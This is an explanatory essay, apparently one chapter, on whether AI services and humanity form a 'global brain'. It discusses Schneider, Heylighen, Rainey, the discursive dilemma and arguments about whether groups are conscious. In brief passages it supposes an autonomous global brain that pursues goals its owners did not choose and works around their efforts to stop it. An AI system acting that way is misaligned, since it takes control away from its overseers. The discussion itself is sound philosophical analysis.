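The early plans for a global brain were somewhat separate from AI. Principia Cybernetica Web contrasted AI's goal of building an independently intelligent machine with its own goal of amplifying the intelligence people already have. Language models have made that distinction harder to maintain, because they learned from a vast amount of human writing and people now use them to think.

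Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, considers a global brain more likely than a single AI that improves itself into near-omniscience. An AI system can draw on far more knowledge than any person, but people produced that knowledge by trying things out in the world. Producing new knowledge requires more such trials, with people choosing what is worth investigating and using sensors, robots and telescopes to investigate it. He envisions people and AI constantly exchanging data and suggestions, and so making up for each other's limits.

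This division of labour is plausible today, though it may not last. Heylighen cites only two case studies as evidence that AI agents still do much worse than people on open-ended research. The limits he describes apply best to a chatbot that only reads and writes. An AI system that runs a laboratory can also gather new data, and people might then contribute little besides the goals.

The economist Topher McDougal includes the rest of nature. His *Gaia Wakes* (2025) takes its name from James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, that the Earth regulates its own temperature and atmosphere as a living organism does. McDougal's hypothesis is that AI could help to form a planetary brain, which would manage the living world more deliberately, and that environmental destruction may be part of what brings it about. (The philosopher Susan Schneider argues that AI services are already drawing people into a global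 brain, with no need for Gaia.)

A crisis can create a need for a global brain without producing one. The biologists W. Ford Doolittle and Richard Dawkins made a similar objection to Lovelock in the early 1980s. Animals have organs that regulate their bodies because, over many generations, animals with better organs left more offspring. The Earth has no offspring and no population of competing planets. Doolittle later softened his view and suggested that selection might work through survival alone, since planets that happen to regulate themselves would last longer. Even so, this would need many planets and a great deal of time. If a global brain has to appear on Earth within a century or so, people would have to build it, and they would first have to agree on what it should regulate.

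## Are people already parts of a global brain?

A global brain might not need anyone to agree on a plan. Companies could build one piece by piece while pursuing profit, and Susan Schneider thinks they may already have done so. Schneider (2026), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, presents the idea as an argument with four premises:

- **Hyperintelligence:** AI keeps improving until one or more "hyperintelligent" systems exist.
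- **Global brain:** At least one of these systems is a global brain, with an integrated presence across the internet that takes in, or works with, the leading apps and search engines.
- **Nodes:** People become nodes in that system by exchanging feedback with it.
- **Parts:** If all of this is true, those people are part of a global brain.

She accepts the premises about hyperintelligence and nodes. She finds it hard to tell whether a global brain exists yet, but expects one within five to ten years if current trends continue. She finished the paper in January 2025, so the forecast period ends in 2035.

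### What counts as a global brain

Schneider uses "hyperintelligent" for both superintelligent systems and what she calls "savant" systems, which have general abilities and far outdo people in some respects but fall well short of them in others. Today's chatbots fit the second description because they can discuss almost any subject and write ten pages in seconds, but also invent facts and tend to agree with whoever is talking to them. She doubts that such systems will be just like people at any stage, because their makers would have to remove some of their abilities. The hyperintelligence premise is therefore true, though partly because her definition is easy to meet.

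Her working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system that

1. is a *complex adaptive system*, like an economy or a flock of birds, whose parts learn and adapt, and which organises itself to some extent and behaves in unexpected ways;
2. draws on a significant amount of the internet's content;
3. has many of the capacities of a human brain, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition;
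4. includes nodes, such as data centres, cameras, sensors and human users;
5. either makes decisions and pursues goals of its own or is under an organisation's control.

A global brain that only does what its organisation wants is "leashed", and one that pursues its own goals is "autonomous". A police state would presumably want a leashed one, but Schneider worries that it could become autonomous. She doesn't claim that either kind would have feelings, or even beliefs and desires in the philosophical sense.

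Most of these conditions are easy to meet. Alphabet, which owns Google, runs Search (with about 92 percent of all searches, by Schneider's figure), Gmail, Maps, Docs and Translate. These services share data and respond to each other, and Alphabet controls them, so they meet the last condition. The requirement of unexpected behaviour is harder to apply. Schneider means weak emergence, and Chalmers pointed out that this depends partly on the observer. An engineer who expected some behaviour and a customer who didn't could both be right while disagreeing about whether Google is a global brain.

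Schneider's own doubts are mostly about secrecy. Governments may run "shadow megasystems" that combine data from public AI services with their own sensors and supercomputers, and outsiders can't know how capable or integrated these systems are. Even someone with access to every data centre, who could measure how much information passes between Gmail and Maps, would still need to know how much has to pass before the two count as one system. Schneider mentions integrated information as a possible measure but doesn't set a threshold.

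### Not quite Heylighen's global brain

Heylighen and Schneider use the name "global brain" for different things. Heylighen's depends on people and would continue with less help if all AI disappeared, since he thinks it existed long before the web. Schneider's could not exist without AI. If all the people disappeared, it would lose many of its nodes but keep its cameras and data centres, at least until the power failed.

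Heylighen also expects one global brain that nobody controls. Schneider allows for several, perhaps one per technology company, and a leashed one would be under its owner's control. She describes the older idea as utopian and doesn't share its picture of the whole internet as a single self-aware mind. Evidence that Google's services are merging would therefore support her view but add little support for his, while a well-functioning world market would support his view but add little support for hers.

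### Part or user?

Schneider calls something that sends data but receives none back, such as a video camera filming a beach, a *u-node*, for unidirectional. A *d-node*, for dynamical, also receives feedback. Someone scrolling through a social media feed is a d-node, because the platform tracks what holds their attention and uses it to choose what to show next, which changes what they think and do. Brain implants might strengthen this feedback, but Schneider thinks a phone is enough to make someone a d-node.

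Many people are clearly in such loops, but that may not make them parts of anything. Two chess players respond to each other's every move, and neither becomes part of the other. One could say that both are parts of a game, and that a user and a search engine are likewise parts of something larger. That larger thing would be closer to Heylighen's global brain than to an artificial system with people attached.

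Schneider also seems to apply a stricter standard to laptops than to people. She doubts that using a laptop makes it part of a person's cognitive system, but on her account, exchanging information through that laptop can make the person part of a global brain. She could answer that a node only has to supply input or compute something for the larger system, which is a much weaker requirement than belonging to a mind. This is a fair answer, but it makes being part of a global brain less dramatic than it sounds.

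Doing some of a system's work may be a better test of being part of it than exchanging feedback with it. In the late 2000s, a security check called reCAPTCHA asked people to prove they were human by typing distorted words, some of them from scanned books that software couldn't read. The typists got little in return except access to a website, and most didn't know they were helping to digitise a book. They were still part of the system that read it, though only for that task and for a few seconds.

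Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, replaces the choice between user and part with five levels, which describe how closely a person and an AI system work together:

| Level | What happens | Status, according to Shi |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental use | The person could drop the tool without changing their mental habits | Current tools |
| Cognitive scaffolding | AI finds or reorganises information, while the person sets the goals and judges the results | Common |
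| Recurrent functional coupling | Lasting routines form, in which each side's next step depends on the other's | Emerging |
| Partial informational integration | Shared records make what both do next depend on their history together | Possible with some AI agents |
| Constitutive cognitive integration | Person and AI together maintain and revise memories of events, and use them in many kinds of thinking | Not established |

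For the highest level, Shi would want to see a person's recollections change the AI's records, and those records measurably reorganise what the person later remembers or infers, with effects that carry over to other tasks. Depending on a system isn't enough, so a navigation app remains an external support even if a driver would be lost without it.

A regular user of social media is probably at the level of recurrent coupling. This is enough for Schneider's nodes premise, but readers who are told they are part of a brain will probably imagine something like the highest level, for which nobody has good evidence. Her argument works if people are part of a global brain in roughly the sense that shoppers are part of a market.

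### Where does the system end?

Even this weaker claim needs a system with a boundary. Schneider calls the difficulty of finding that boundary the *network identification problem*. Different AI networks can use the same app and do different things with its data, so the networks overlap. Some of their members may also be hidden.

Suppose a woman checks a weather app every morning. The app sends her location to a forecasting service, a map company and an advertising exchange, which passes it to forty bidders. If ownership determines where a network ends, she belongs to the weather company's network and perhaps to no other. If any flow of data is enough to make someone part of a network, she belongs to the networks of all these companies, along with everybody who has ever seen one of the bidders' advertisements. Schneider concludes that a d-node can't know how many global brains it belongs to,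 and that specialists may not be able to tell either.

More information would reveal the hidden members but wouldn't determine which boundary is right. The studies of cities had the same problem. One could draw the boundary where the parts depend on each other least, but even a hundred Wikipedia editors could be divided in far too many ways to check.

A global brain could have vague edges and still exist, as clouds and cities do. But Schneider needs to show that particular people are inside one, and vague edges make that hard.

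### The test from biology

Biologists use fairly strict criteria to decide when many living things count as one. *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), by John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry, describes a handful of events that changed how life is organised or how it passes on information. Genes joined into chromosomes, two kinds of microbe merged into the complex cell, single cells became animals and plants, and solitary insects formed colonies. The book also includes human language, which changed how information travels but didn't by itself make people parts of a larger organism.

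Their successors call the narrower kind of event an *evolutionary transition in individuality*. Parts that could reproduce independently come to form a whole that reproduces and that natural selection acts on as a unit. The parts divide the labour and have little opportunity to compete at the whole's expense. Schneider thinks market forces, regulation and the cost of computing shape a global brain, and she doesn't claim that it would arise through such a transition. But anyone who calls humanity a superorganism is claiming something close to one.

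*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (Rainey, 2023) describes an experiment in which selection between groups held down competition within them. Researchers started a community of bacteria in each of 60 small wells, with equal numbers of red and green cells. The two types differed only in their fluorescent protein, but the green ones grew slightly faster. Every 48 hours, the researchers discarded half of the communities and used each remaining one to start two more. When they chose which communities to keep at random, green had taken over every well after 35 rounds, but both colours survived when they kept the communities closest to an even mix, which looked yellow.

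The yellow communities needed neighbours that could fail and be replaced. Humanity as a whole has no such neighbours, so it is like a single well. Countries compete to some extent, but there are few of them, they seldom disappear, and people and ideas move between them. Laws and shared norms restrain conflict among people, although wars and tax havens suggest that they do so much less effectively than a healthy body restrains conflict among its cells.

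Humanity does better on **division of labour**, since hardly anyone today could make their own shoes, medicine and electricity. In *Human societal development*, Yohay Carmel considers whether society is going through such a transition, and treats size, specialisation and inseparability as its signs. He traces six steps from bands of foragers to a single global network, though he is more tentative about the last.

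But the specialisation that matters most in these transitions is reproductive. Most worker bees leave egg-laying to the queen, and most cells in an animal will never contribute to a sperm or an egg. People have nothing comparable. The biologist Daniel McShea adds that human specialisation is mostly behavioural and mostly reversible, so a dentist can become a baker. He also notes that cells lose internal parts as they become components of an organism, and finds little sign of a similar loss in people. People also don't fit into a neat hierarchy. A liver cell belongs to one liver, whereas a person can belong to a family, a firm, a church and a chess club, each with different members. These overlapping groups are a social version of Schneider's overlapping networks.

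When a honeybee swarm looks for a hollow, its colony is reproducing. The swarm leaves a daughter colony behind, and because each colony descends from a single queen, offspring colonies resemble their parents. Human societies rarely establish colonies, and never in the numbers required for natural selection to build complicated adaptations.

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, considers this failure decisive. He distinguishes three ways to win an evolutionary contest: lasting longer, growing larger (as when a stand of aspen spreads over a hillside) and leaving more offspring. Societies mostly compete by lasting and growing, but only competition through offspring has produced organisms as tightly organised as animals. McShea, who made the argument before him, admits that these judgements are impressionistic, because nobody has compared the rates at which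 societies and organisms grow, die and reproduce.

Some researchers reject such a strict standard. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, point out that people pool risks, raise children cooperatively and depend on each other to survive, as members of an evolving group should. *Evolution and sustainability* reports proposals that humans are in a partial or ongoing transition. Dinah Davison and Richard Michod look for the new individual in culture instead. Hunting large animals requires traditions for making weapons, finding prey and processing meat, and they suggest that these traditions might evolve together as a unit. Nejad Kourki replies that traditions are more like an organism's traits than like an organism. He seems right that something has to reproduce for the theory to explain anything. Calling the transition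 "partial" also leaves open whether it will ever be completed.

Humanity therefore fails the test as one organism. It could still contain a global brain, because a group can think together without reproducing as a unit. The navigators on Hutchins's ship, for example, worked out its position together. Shi likewise separates evolutionary individuals from cognitive ones. But failing the test does remove a reason for optimism, since no process has fitted people to the needs of the planet as evolution fitted bees to their colonies.

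### Would adding AI change the answer?

Rainey thinks that people are very unlikely to form anything like a beehive, but that a person and an AI system could rather easily become a single evolutionary unit. Parents would only have to pass on the contents of their AI devices, shaped by years of use, to their children's devices. Pairs of a person and an AI would then vary, reproduce and inherit traits, and selection could favour the pairs that work well together. A law could set this up, and he warns that a government or religious group could use it to spread whatever it liked.

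He calls such transitions "imminently realizable", which may be true of the law but probably isn't true of the evolution. The 35 rounds of the bacterial experiment took 70 days. At 25 years to a human generation, 35 rounds would take 875 years. Companies also replace their AI models every few months, so a model inherited from an earlier generation is unlikely to give someone much of an advantage.

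Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, describes two ways that humans and AI could form new individuals. AI systems might reproduce and evolve on their own and then become partners of humans, or children might inherit AI from their parents. A lasting AI infrastructure that doesn't reproduce could change which people thrive, but it wouldn't form a new individual with them. Rainey and Michael Hochberg had imagined such an infrastructure in an opinion piece. Its opening paragraphs, reproduced in *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Bownds, 2025), describe the infrastructure as diffuse in structure and unified in function. This sounds much like Schneider's global brain, but on Rainey's later account it wouldn't meet the biological test for a new individual.

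Companies could change faster than families. Rainey suggests that a firm might store its routines and accumulated knowledge in an AI system, which people could copy to start new firms. If those firms resembled their parent and competed with others, selection could begin to act on combinations of business and AI. Selection would probably favour employees who follow the system's instructions. Rainey uses the complex cell to warn that starting the partnership wouldn't guarantee people the better position in it. One of the two microbes that formed the complex cell gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, while the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes.

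This would still produce many competing units rather than a single planetary one. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect intelligence to grow like a city rather than a single "meta-mind". They expect people to move in and out of groups of humans and AI agents many times a day. All three work with a research team at Google, Schneider's main example, but their picture fits the overlapping networks better than hers does.

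### Evidence for and against

Undirected recovery from damage would be better evidence for a global brain than more cables and users, since the telephone network had plenty of both. After a stroke, other regions of a brain can sometimes take over a lost function without anyone directing them. When a large cloud provider fails, researchers could check whether other services take over its work in ways that no engineer planned. If they just stop, or switch to a backup prepared in advance, they look more like ordinary infrastructure.

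Researchers could also draw the boundary of a supposed global brain in several ways, such as by who owns the services, how much data they exchange, and which of them fail together. If these methods picked out largely the same services, researchers would have a definite system to study and could ask whether a given person was part of it. If the results had little in common, that would be evidence for comparing the services to a city rather than a brain.

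An experiment could help to show whether people are parts of a global brain or only users of it. A company could pick some towns at random and, for six months, stop learning from their residents and stop personalising what they see. If the service worked as well as before in those towns, and the residents' judgements stayed the same, they were only users. If both changed, and the residents also remembered or reasoned differently when they were offline, they had been more than users.

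If a global brain were autonomous, we would expect it to pursue some goal that neither its owners nor its users chose, and to find another way when they blocked it. A group of services that kept steering people towards something that cost every owner money, even after the owners had tried to stop it, would be much stronger evidence of this than a feed that makes people angry, because anger keeps people watching and that earns the feed's owner money.

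On the biological claim, Carmel predicts that society's control over its members will increase as the transition proceeds. Greater control would be weak evidence, because a government can install more cameras for its own reasons. Better evidence would be hundreds of firms starting other firms like themselves, with the most successful lineages spreading. This test could not be applied to humanity as a whole, because there is only one, unless people settled other planets and those settlements founded more settlements.

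## When does a group have a mind of its own?

People say that a court believed a witness or wants to discourage fraud, although a court is clearly not an organism. It doesn't reproduce, and its members spend much of their time apart. If people mean these statements literally, they are treating the court as a group agent; otherwise, they are talking loosely about the judges.

In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2015) defines an agent as anything that has beliefs and desires and can act on them. Anything that functions as a belief or desire counts as one, so cats and robots qualify. The shoppers in a supermarket don't qualify as a group, because nothing about them as a collection functions as a belief or desire. Two people carrying a piano downstairs needn't form a group agent either. Each intends to get the piano down with the other's help, and these individual intentions are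 enough to explain what they do.

A group that acts on its beliefs needs beliefs that fit together. Voting can't guarantee this, even if every voter is perfectly logical.

### Three judges and a contract

Suppose that three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable if there was a valid contract (call this p) and his conduct would breach a contract of that kind (q), and not otherwise. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take this example from the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager:

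| | p: valid contract? | q: breach? | p and q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge reasons correctly. But if the court votes separately on each question, it holds that there was a contract, that the defendant breached it, and that he isn't liable. This happens because only one judge is in both the majority that finds a contract and the majority that finds a breach. This problem, called the *discursive dilemma*, can arise in any group that has to give reasons for its decisions.

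The dilemma needn't be rare. If judges answered the first two questions by flipping coins, a court of three would face it in 6 of 64 possible cases, or about 9 percent, and a very large court in about 25 percent. Past decisions can cause it too. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. If it also wants to balance the budget, it is committed to spending cuts elsewhere, which most members may oppose when they vote in September.

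### The impossibility theorem

Perhaps some cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid the trouble. List and Pettit proved that no rule can do so while meeting a few conditions that majority voting meets. They considered a group of at least two people who have to judge p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". They wanted the group's judgments to be *complete* (for each proposition, it accepts either the proposition or its negation), *consistent* (it never accepts both) and *deductively closed* (it accepts whatever follows from what it accepts). The theorem is that no rule always achieves this if it satisfies the following conditions:

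- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every combination of opinions the members might hold, provided that each member's own opinions are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if members swap opinions with each other.
- *Systematicity*: the group's view of a proposition depends only on the members' views of that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

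The proof is short for three people. Anonymity makes it irrelevant who supports a proposition, and systematicity makes it irrelevant which proposition it is, so whether the group accepts it can depend only on the number of supporters. When one person accepts "p and q", the other two accept its negation, and the group has to accept exactly one of these propositions. It must therefore accept any proposition with two supporters and none with one, or the reverse.

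Suppose two supporters are enough for the group to accept a proposition. In the judges' case, p and q have two supporters each, so the group accepts both and therefore has to accept "p and q". But the negation of "p and q" also has two supporters, so the group accepts that too and contradicts itself.

Now suppose one supporter is enough for the group to accept a proposition. If one person accepts only p, another only q, and the third neither, the group accepts both p and q, so it has to accept "p and q", which nobody supports. The group therefore accepts a proposition with no supporters and rejects its negation, which has three. But then if all three people accept p and reject q, the group will reject p, which has three supporters, and accept "p and q", which has none. That is absurd, since p follows from "p and q". So neither rule works, and there are no other rules to consider.

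A second paper by List and Pettit, *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2004), compares this with earlier results about preferences. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's theorem that no voting system can combine people's rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking while meeting a few reasonable conditions.

Real groups get by because they give something up:

| What the group gives up | How it decides | The price |
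|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | By majority vote, once discussion has brought members closer together | The method can fail if they stay far apart |
| Anonymity | One person, such as a director, decides | The others' opinions don't count |
| Systematicity | By majority vote on the premises, from which the conclusion follows | The group may adopt a conclusion that most members reject |
| Completeness | By accepting only what a large majority accepts | The group often has no view |

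The first method can work even when members disagree, as long as there is an odd number of them and they can line up so that, on every question, all the yeses stand on one side and all the noes on the other. The person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the group adopts that person's consistent opinions. The last method always gives consistent results when the required majority is larger than (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of questions. With three questions that is more than two thirds, so a court of three would have to be unanimous, and in the contract case it would decide nothing.

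A group that votes on each premise separately can reach a conclusion that none of its members hold. List and Pettit imagine an employee-owned company deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. The employees agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and the loss of pay is bearable. With three employees, each claim can win by two votes to one while each employee rejects a different one. The company then gives up the pay rise, although every employee thinks it shouldn't.

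A group can avoid this by choosing another method, but any group whose views must be complete and consistent, whatever its members think, will sometimes have to overrule a majority of them. List and Pettit therefore think that such a group has views of its own.

### Is the group's view only shorthand?

A sceptic can reply that "the court believes" is just shorthand for talking about the judges. The philosopher Anthony Quinton held a similar view in the 1970s. On the simplest version, a group believes something when most of its members do. The contract case is a counterexample to that version, because a court that votes on the premises finds the defendant liable there even though most of its judges think he isn't.

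A group's view depends on its procedure, and often on its earlier decisions, as well as on its members' opinions. If the court voted only on the verdict, the same three judges with the same opinions would let the defendant off. So "the court holds him liable" isn't just short for "most judges accept p and most accept q", as a sceptic might claim. Anyone who knew the opinions, the procedure and the earlier decisions could work out the verdict, so the group's view is weakly emergent at most, but polling the members would not be enough to discover it.

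List also argues that our best theories of how firms behave in markets treat them as agents with beliefs and aims, and that we should provisionally believe in whatever our best theories refer to. This argument is weaker than it looks, because scientists also refer to frictionless surfaces and average families, which don't exist. But we have good reason to treat a firm as an agent, because a rival who knows nothing about its managers can often predict that it will cut its prices, and the prediction may still hold if the managers are replaced. The conclusion is modest, since the definition of an agent is so undemanding that List thinks even a thermostat might meet it, though calling a thermostat an agent explains nothing that its wiring doesn't.

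### A nation that simulates a mind

An agent in this thin sense needn't feel anything. List distinguishes awareness from experience. The FBI is aware of a piece of evidence if it has the evidence on file and can report it and act on it, but it has experience only if there is something it is like to be the FBI. He cites a study by Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz in which people were much more willing to attribute intentions to groups than feelings. He also cites a later study suggesting that the reluctance to attribute feelings to groups varies between cultures.

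The classic thought experiment on the subject comes from Ned Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978). Functionalists define a mental state by its causes and effects. Pain, very roughly, is the state that results from damage to the skin and leads to worry and a cry of "ouch". Block illustrates the approach with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents. In its first state, the machine gives a Coke for a dime. If it receives a nickel instead, it gives nothing and moves to its second state. There it gives a Coke for a nickel, or a Coke and a nickel in change for a dime, and returns to the first state. Anything that follows these four rules is such a machine, whatever it is made of.

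On the simplest functionalist theory, a person follows a much longer table of rules. Block imagined that the government of China gave one rule to each of a billion citizens, along with a two-way radio connected to an artificial body. Satellites would display a letter for the current state. One citizen might only have to watch for the letter G and input 17, then press button 191 and change the letter to M. For an hour, the nation and the body would respond to everything exactly as some particular person would. If the theory is right, the system would also have that person's pains and thoughts, but Block doubted that it would have any experience at all.

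He admitted that intuitions like this are unreliable, since it also seems implausible that grey matter could produce experience. But we know that brains can produce experience, because we have brains and experiences. We have no such evidence about the nation. Its cries of pain wouldn't provide any, because its designers built it to imitate someone who cries out, and that is enough to explain them.

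*A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) discusses a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, who calculated that Block's scheme would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. The number is so large because Block assigned a person to each rule, and the number of rules grows quickly. A hundred million on-off switches, for example, have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so it is unclear why anyone should trust an intuition about it. If each person did the job of one neuron instead, the scheme would need some 86 billion people, or about sixty jobs for each person in China today. This answers the Churchlands' objection fairly well, at least for someone who thinks that copying the neurons' signals is enough to produce a mind.

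### Is the United States conscious?

Block's nation needs radios and an unusual government. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, argues that an ordinary country may already have what it takes. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If materialism is true, we are conscious because of how our matter is organised.
2. Rabbits are conscious, so the organisation doesn't have to produce great intelligence.
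3. Aliens who behaved much as we do would be conscious too, even if their bodies worked very differently.
4. Some of those aliens could be scattered through space, or consist of smaller animals.
5. The United States has the kinds of organisation that materialists usually cite to explain consciousness, and to at least the same degree as a rabbit.
6. So if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

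The fourth step relies on two invented species. "Supersquids" keep most of their brain in a thousand tentacles, which signal to each other with light. They can detach the tentacles and send them hunting across the sea while still thinking as one animal. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. They think about ten times more slowly than people and enjoy Shakespeare, though no single insect knows anything about him. Schwitzgebel thinks that we would accept both as conscious if we met them, and that only a prejudice against scattered things stops us from considering whether a country might be conscious too.

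For the fifth step, Schwitzgebel compares quantities of information. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, each with about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells per eye, and most of what they see is the work of other people. If 1/300 of this stimulation counts as communication, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. This count is generous, because a painted wall doesn't tell a viewer much about the painter. Schwitzgebel points out, however, that mice manage with fewer than 10⁸ neurons, and that quantity matters less than what the information is for.

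Schwitzgebel gives many examples of coordinated behavior by the United States. It invades other countries and makes peace, and its army detours around mountains. It watches for asteroids and monitors itself through the census. Its diplomats announce its position to other countries, which answer. Schwitzgebel asks whether all this takes less coordination than a hamster has.

None of these examples applies easily to the whole planet. Humanity has no foreign ministry and nobody to negotiate with, and Schwitzgebel suggests that the United States may differ in this respect from humanity as a whole. So someone could accept his conclusion about one country and still doubt that there is a conscious global brain.

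### Can a mind have minds in it?

One way to resist Schwitzgebel is to rule out *nested minds*, minds that have other minds as parts. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hilary Putnam stipulated that nothing capable of feeling pain has parts that can feel pain separately. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single thing that feels pain, but he gave no argument that it couldn't be one.

Block objected to rules like Putnam's with a thought experiment. In a distant region, people much smaller than an electron fly tiny spaceships in formations that exactly imitate our elementary particles. A traveller settles there, and after a few years of eating the local food and breathing the local air, her body consists mostly of these ships. Her neurons work as before and she notices no change. Putnam's rule implies that she has stopped feeling pain, which is hard to believe.

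The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi has a rule with more theory behind it. His *integrated information theory* identifies consciousness with integrated information, or phi, the quantity that Engel and Malone used to study groups at work. On this theory, even a photodiode, a simple light sensor, might have a trace of consciousness. Under the *exclusion postulate*, when systems overlap or one contains another, only the one with the most phi can be conscious. A person's brain presumably integrates far more information than the person's country does, so only the person is conscious. Tononi defends the postulate mainly by arguing that we shouldn't assume more conscious beings than we need.

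Schwitzgebel replies that the rule would make people's experience depend on strange things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each voter has a phi of 40 and that a huge, elaborate election raises the electorate's phi to 39.9. One more postal vote takes it to 40.1. The electorate then becomes conscious and every voter stops being conscious, though they carry on talking and filling in ballots as before.

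Stronger links can do the same as extra parts. If a surgeon joined two people's brains with a cable and slowly widened it, then on Tononi's theory their two experiences would end and a single new one would begin when the joint phi passed that of each separate brain. The neuroscientist Christof Koch, Tononi's collaborator, accepts this consequence. Some evidence supports him, because cutting the main connection between the halves of a brain may produce two streams of experience, though researchers disagree about that. An abrupt change is possible in principle, just as water boils at a definite temperature. But we can see water boil, and the voters would give no sign of the change, even to themselves.

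The change could be gradual if there were sometimes no definite number of minds. Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2023) consider this possibility in *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons*. If they are sometimes indefinite in number, no single postal vote would have to make the difference, but we would have to give up the common assumption that minds can always be counted.

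In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, François Kammerer (2015) proposes a narrower rule. Roughly, a whole isn't conscious if it behaves as though it were only because some of its parts consciously think about the whole. This doesn't exclude an anthead, because no insect has to think about the anthead, and it doesn't exclude Block's traveller either. It does exclude the United States if soldiers and senators can play their parts only by thinking about the United States. The idea has some appeal, since a car with a driver avoids obstacles cleverly, but nobody thinks the car and driver form a second mind.

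Schwitzgebel (2016) replies in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* by imagining Leo, who processes video from a deep-sea trench for a conscious group. On Monday he has never heard of the group. On Tuesday he learns about it, but his work doesn't change. On Wednesday he is depressed and wants to stop, and only the thought of the group losing its sight there keeps him going. On Thursday he feels better. The video is the same all week, but on Wednesday Leo's part depends on his thinking about the group, so Kammerer's rule seems to imply that the group can't see the trench that day. Kammerer could insist that Leo's job never strictly requires the thought, since he managed without it on Monday. But then it is doubtful whether a soldier's job requires such thoughts either.

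Kammerer justifies his rule by arguing that we shouldn't call a whole conscious if its parts' mental states already explain what it does. Schwitzgebel answers that cells might explain what a person does, yet we don't conclude that the person has no mind. Group explanations can also be simpler. An army may land at a certain place because the route to the capital is clearest from there, and an account of every private's motives would be much longer. He adds that the rule leaves open whether other groups are conscious. This reply does less to defend his claim about the United States, but he says he chose that country only as the most plausible example.

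### Too loose, or too slow?

Other critics accept nested minds in principle but deny that countries have the right structure. List argues from integrated information theory that group agents have very little phi, the theory's measure of integrated information. Kramer's *What it might be like to be a group agent* sets out List's three reasons: most interaction in an organisation happens within departments, a board would work nearly as well if one director voted at random, and individuals do most of the thinking. On this view, a country might be about as conscious as a photodiode, even without the exclusion postulate.

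These reasons are sensible but hard to turn into a measurement. Brains also have specialised regions and keep working when some neurons misfire, so what matters is how much integration remains. Nobody can calculate that for a country, which has far too many parts. Kramer thinks groups could in principle be integrated enough. He grants that their experience would probably be very unlike ours, and that anyone who believes in group experience has to explain how it relates to the members' experiences. Panpsychists, who think even the smallest things have some experience, must similarly explain how small experiences could combine into a large one.

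List sees a reason to deny companies the moral standing of people if they feel nothing. But Kramer reports an argument by Matthew Baddorf that a group without consciousness has no mind and so can't be accountable for what it does. Someone who accepted both arguments couldn't treat an oil company as a victim or hold it responsible for its actions, and would have to blame its managers instead.

Speed is another possible requirement. The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that consciousness depends on fast, high-capacity synchrony between neurons, which nothing outside the head can currently match. That may be true of animals on Earth, but as a general rule it would exclude planet-sized aliens whose thoughts take hours to cross their brains, even if they spoke wisely. Block had already dismissed a similar objection to his slow-moving nation. He wrote that we might meet creatures who looked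 almost motionless until we filmed them and sped up the film, and that they might need slow-motion films to make sense of us.

In correspondence with Schwitzgebel, David Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that a country's abilities come mostly from those of its people and only a little from the way they interact. An anthead run by two clever little people talking to each other inside it might converse very well, but there would be little reason to credit it with a third mind. Schwitzgebel replies that specialised parts of a rabbit's brain may do most of the work of spotting a snake and then pass on the result. He also thinks that 300 million people exchanging huge amounts of information are too different from two people talking for the comparison to settle much.

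Chalmers's suggestion still seems the most promising because it offers a reason to distinguish between groups, though nobody has yet turned it into a measure. In a swarm of bees, the scouts compare nest sites only by interacting with each other. In a government, one well-briefed minister may compare all the options alone, and the rest of the system carries out her choice. By this standard, a swarm has a better claim to a mind than many governments do, even though their achievements would suggest the opposite.

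Fred Dretske objected that a country's representations depend on the minds of others, just as a column of mercury represents the temperature only because people use it that way. Schwitzgebel answers that the people who read a thermometer are outside it, while citizens are parts of their country. Daniel Dennett objected that calling a country conscious is misleading because it invites us to imagine something like a person. This is a good warning, and Schwitzgebel mostly heeds it by not claiming to know what, if anything, a country feels when it enforces an embargo.

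The last option is to require neurons, or something close to them. John Searle thought that a conscious system must have the same causal powers as a brain, but left it to future science to identify them. *China brain* describes Gualtiero Piccinini's theory as tying mental states to the concrete mechanisms that carry out their functions, so copying the pattern of signals by radio wouldn't automatically produce a mind. This lets us deny that Block's nation has a mind without giving up much, but leaves us unsure about the aliens until someone specifies which features of the mechanism matter.

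Schwitzgebel isn't sure how to take his own conclusion. It may be a reason to believe that the United States is conscious, a challenge to find a principle that excludes it, or a warning against theories meant to cover every possible mind. It seems best to read it as a challenge. Each principle proposed so far either has odd results of its own or is still too vague to apply, but the case for the United States depends on a loose list of features that materialists mention, and no established theory implies that those features are enough for consciousness.

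### Otto's notebook

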